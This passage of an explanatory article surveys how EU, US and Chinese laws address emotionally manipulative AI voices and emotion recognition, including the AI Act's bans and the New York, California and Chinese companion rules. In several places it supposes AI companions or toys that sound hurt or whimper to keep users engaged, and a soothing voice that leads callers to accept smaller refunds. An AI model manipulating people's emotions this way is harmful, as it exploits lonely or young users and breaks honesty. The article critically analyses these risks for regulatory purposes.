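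The results could also be hard to defend in a dispute. Hume AI cautions that an answer can change when the other questions in the request change, or when the company updates the model. Hume's log of past requests doesn't store the answers. An auditor should save the recording, the full list of questions, the date and the answers. People should also listen to any call that might lead to a penalty.

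### What is now law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025, including subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This ban applies only if the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban isn't limited to words, so a tone of voice could qualify. The main obstacle to applying it is the threshold for harm. A companion that kept a user talking for ten more minutes by sounding hurt would probably fall below that threshold, while one that drew a user into months of severe dependence might not. The ban applies whether distorting people's behaviour was the system's objective or only its effect, which should help against models that learn to sound hurt without being instructed to. The developer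 could still deny that the technique was "purposefully" manipulative.

A related ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. It could apply to a toy that whimpers to stop a child from putting it away, again if significant harm was likely. Loneliness isn't clearly covered, although it is the vulnerability an AI companion can most easily exploit.

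The AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from the voice as well as the face. A school therefore can't normally use an AI tutor that detects frustration in a pupil's voice and softens its own in response. It could use one that speaks gently to every pupil, because that tutor doesn't infer emotions.

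MorphCast's contract describes this ban too narrowly. It forbids customers to infer employees' emotions for decisions on matters such as hiring, discipline and performance. The law isn't limited to such decisions, so an employer who monitored staff moods out of curiosity could comply with that clause and still break the law. MorphCast separately requires customers to obey all applicable laws, but a customer who relied on the narrower clause could make an expensive mistake.

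The workplace ban doesn't cover a call-centre system that softens its voice for an angry customer, because the customer isn't at work there. But in the announcements that Releasebot reprints, Hume AI also suggests asking whether agents sound reassuring, and using tags for frustration or anger to choose calls for coaching human staff. If the software scores an employee's voice, an EU employer has to decide whether this means inferring an emotion or only describing a sound. An employer who treats a high anger score as proof that an employee was angry is clearly inferring an emotion.

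Since 2 August 2026 developers have also had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Under Article 50(3), an organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. The second duty goes beyond Hume AI's acceptable-use policy, because telling a caller that she is talking to an AI doesn't tell her that software is analysing her tone. It still falls short of the ongoing informed consent that The Hume Initiative asks for, because a company can inform people without offering them a way to refuse.

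The AI Act generally classes the emotion recognition it permits as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, records and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so operators will have to wait to benefit from those duties.

### Companion laws in the United States and China

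New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Providers must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also remind users, at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. The reminder may be spoken, so a companion could deliver it in a wistful tone that makes users feel sorry for it, and the law doesn't clearly prevent this. According to Emotional AI Lab, New York has since moved to bar companion bots for minors.

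California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. A provider must disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and must maintain a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If the provider knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue, a right users don't have under Hume AI's contract.

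One exemption in SB 243 comes close to regulating how a voice sounds. The law generally excludes stand-alone smart speakers, but only if they don't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce output "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". A speaker that sobbed or flirted might therefore lose the exemption. Its provider would then have to make disclosures and take the law's other precautions, but wouldn't have to remove the sobbing.

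The same law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it doesn't cover the complaints line whose soothing voice makes callers accept smaller refunds. Legislators also considered restricting features that encourage more engagement, similar to the Hume Initiative's ban, but removed that provision before the law passed. Consumer law against deceptive practices still applies to both the complaints line and the companion, though a claimant would have to show that the voice misled people about something that mattered.

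China regulates this most directly. Its rules on humanlike AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users through text, images, sound or video. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and barred providers from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Under rules like these, a regulator could ask why an AI companion sounds hurt at bedtime without first proving that the user suffered significant harm.

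The rules had visible effects before anyone reported a penalty. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents as the start date approached. That may have removed some manipulative companions, and probably some harmless ones that people valued. Broad rules on emotion have this drawback because a company that can't tell which voices are legal may find it cheaper to withdraw them all.

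These laws regulate tone indirectly, through a company's purpose, the harm to users or the setting in which software reads their emotions. None specifies how a voice must sound. A legislature could go further, without choosing acceptable tones itself, by requiring companion providers to keep a random sample of audio, with users' consent, and to give regulators access to it along with the prompts and the targets used in training. An inspector could then hear how the voice responds when people try to hang up. Because recordings of intimate conversations are sensitive, the sample should be small and the provider should delete it after a fixed period.
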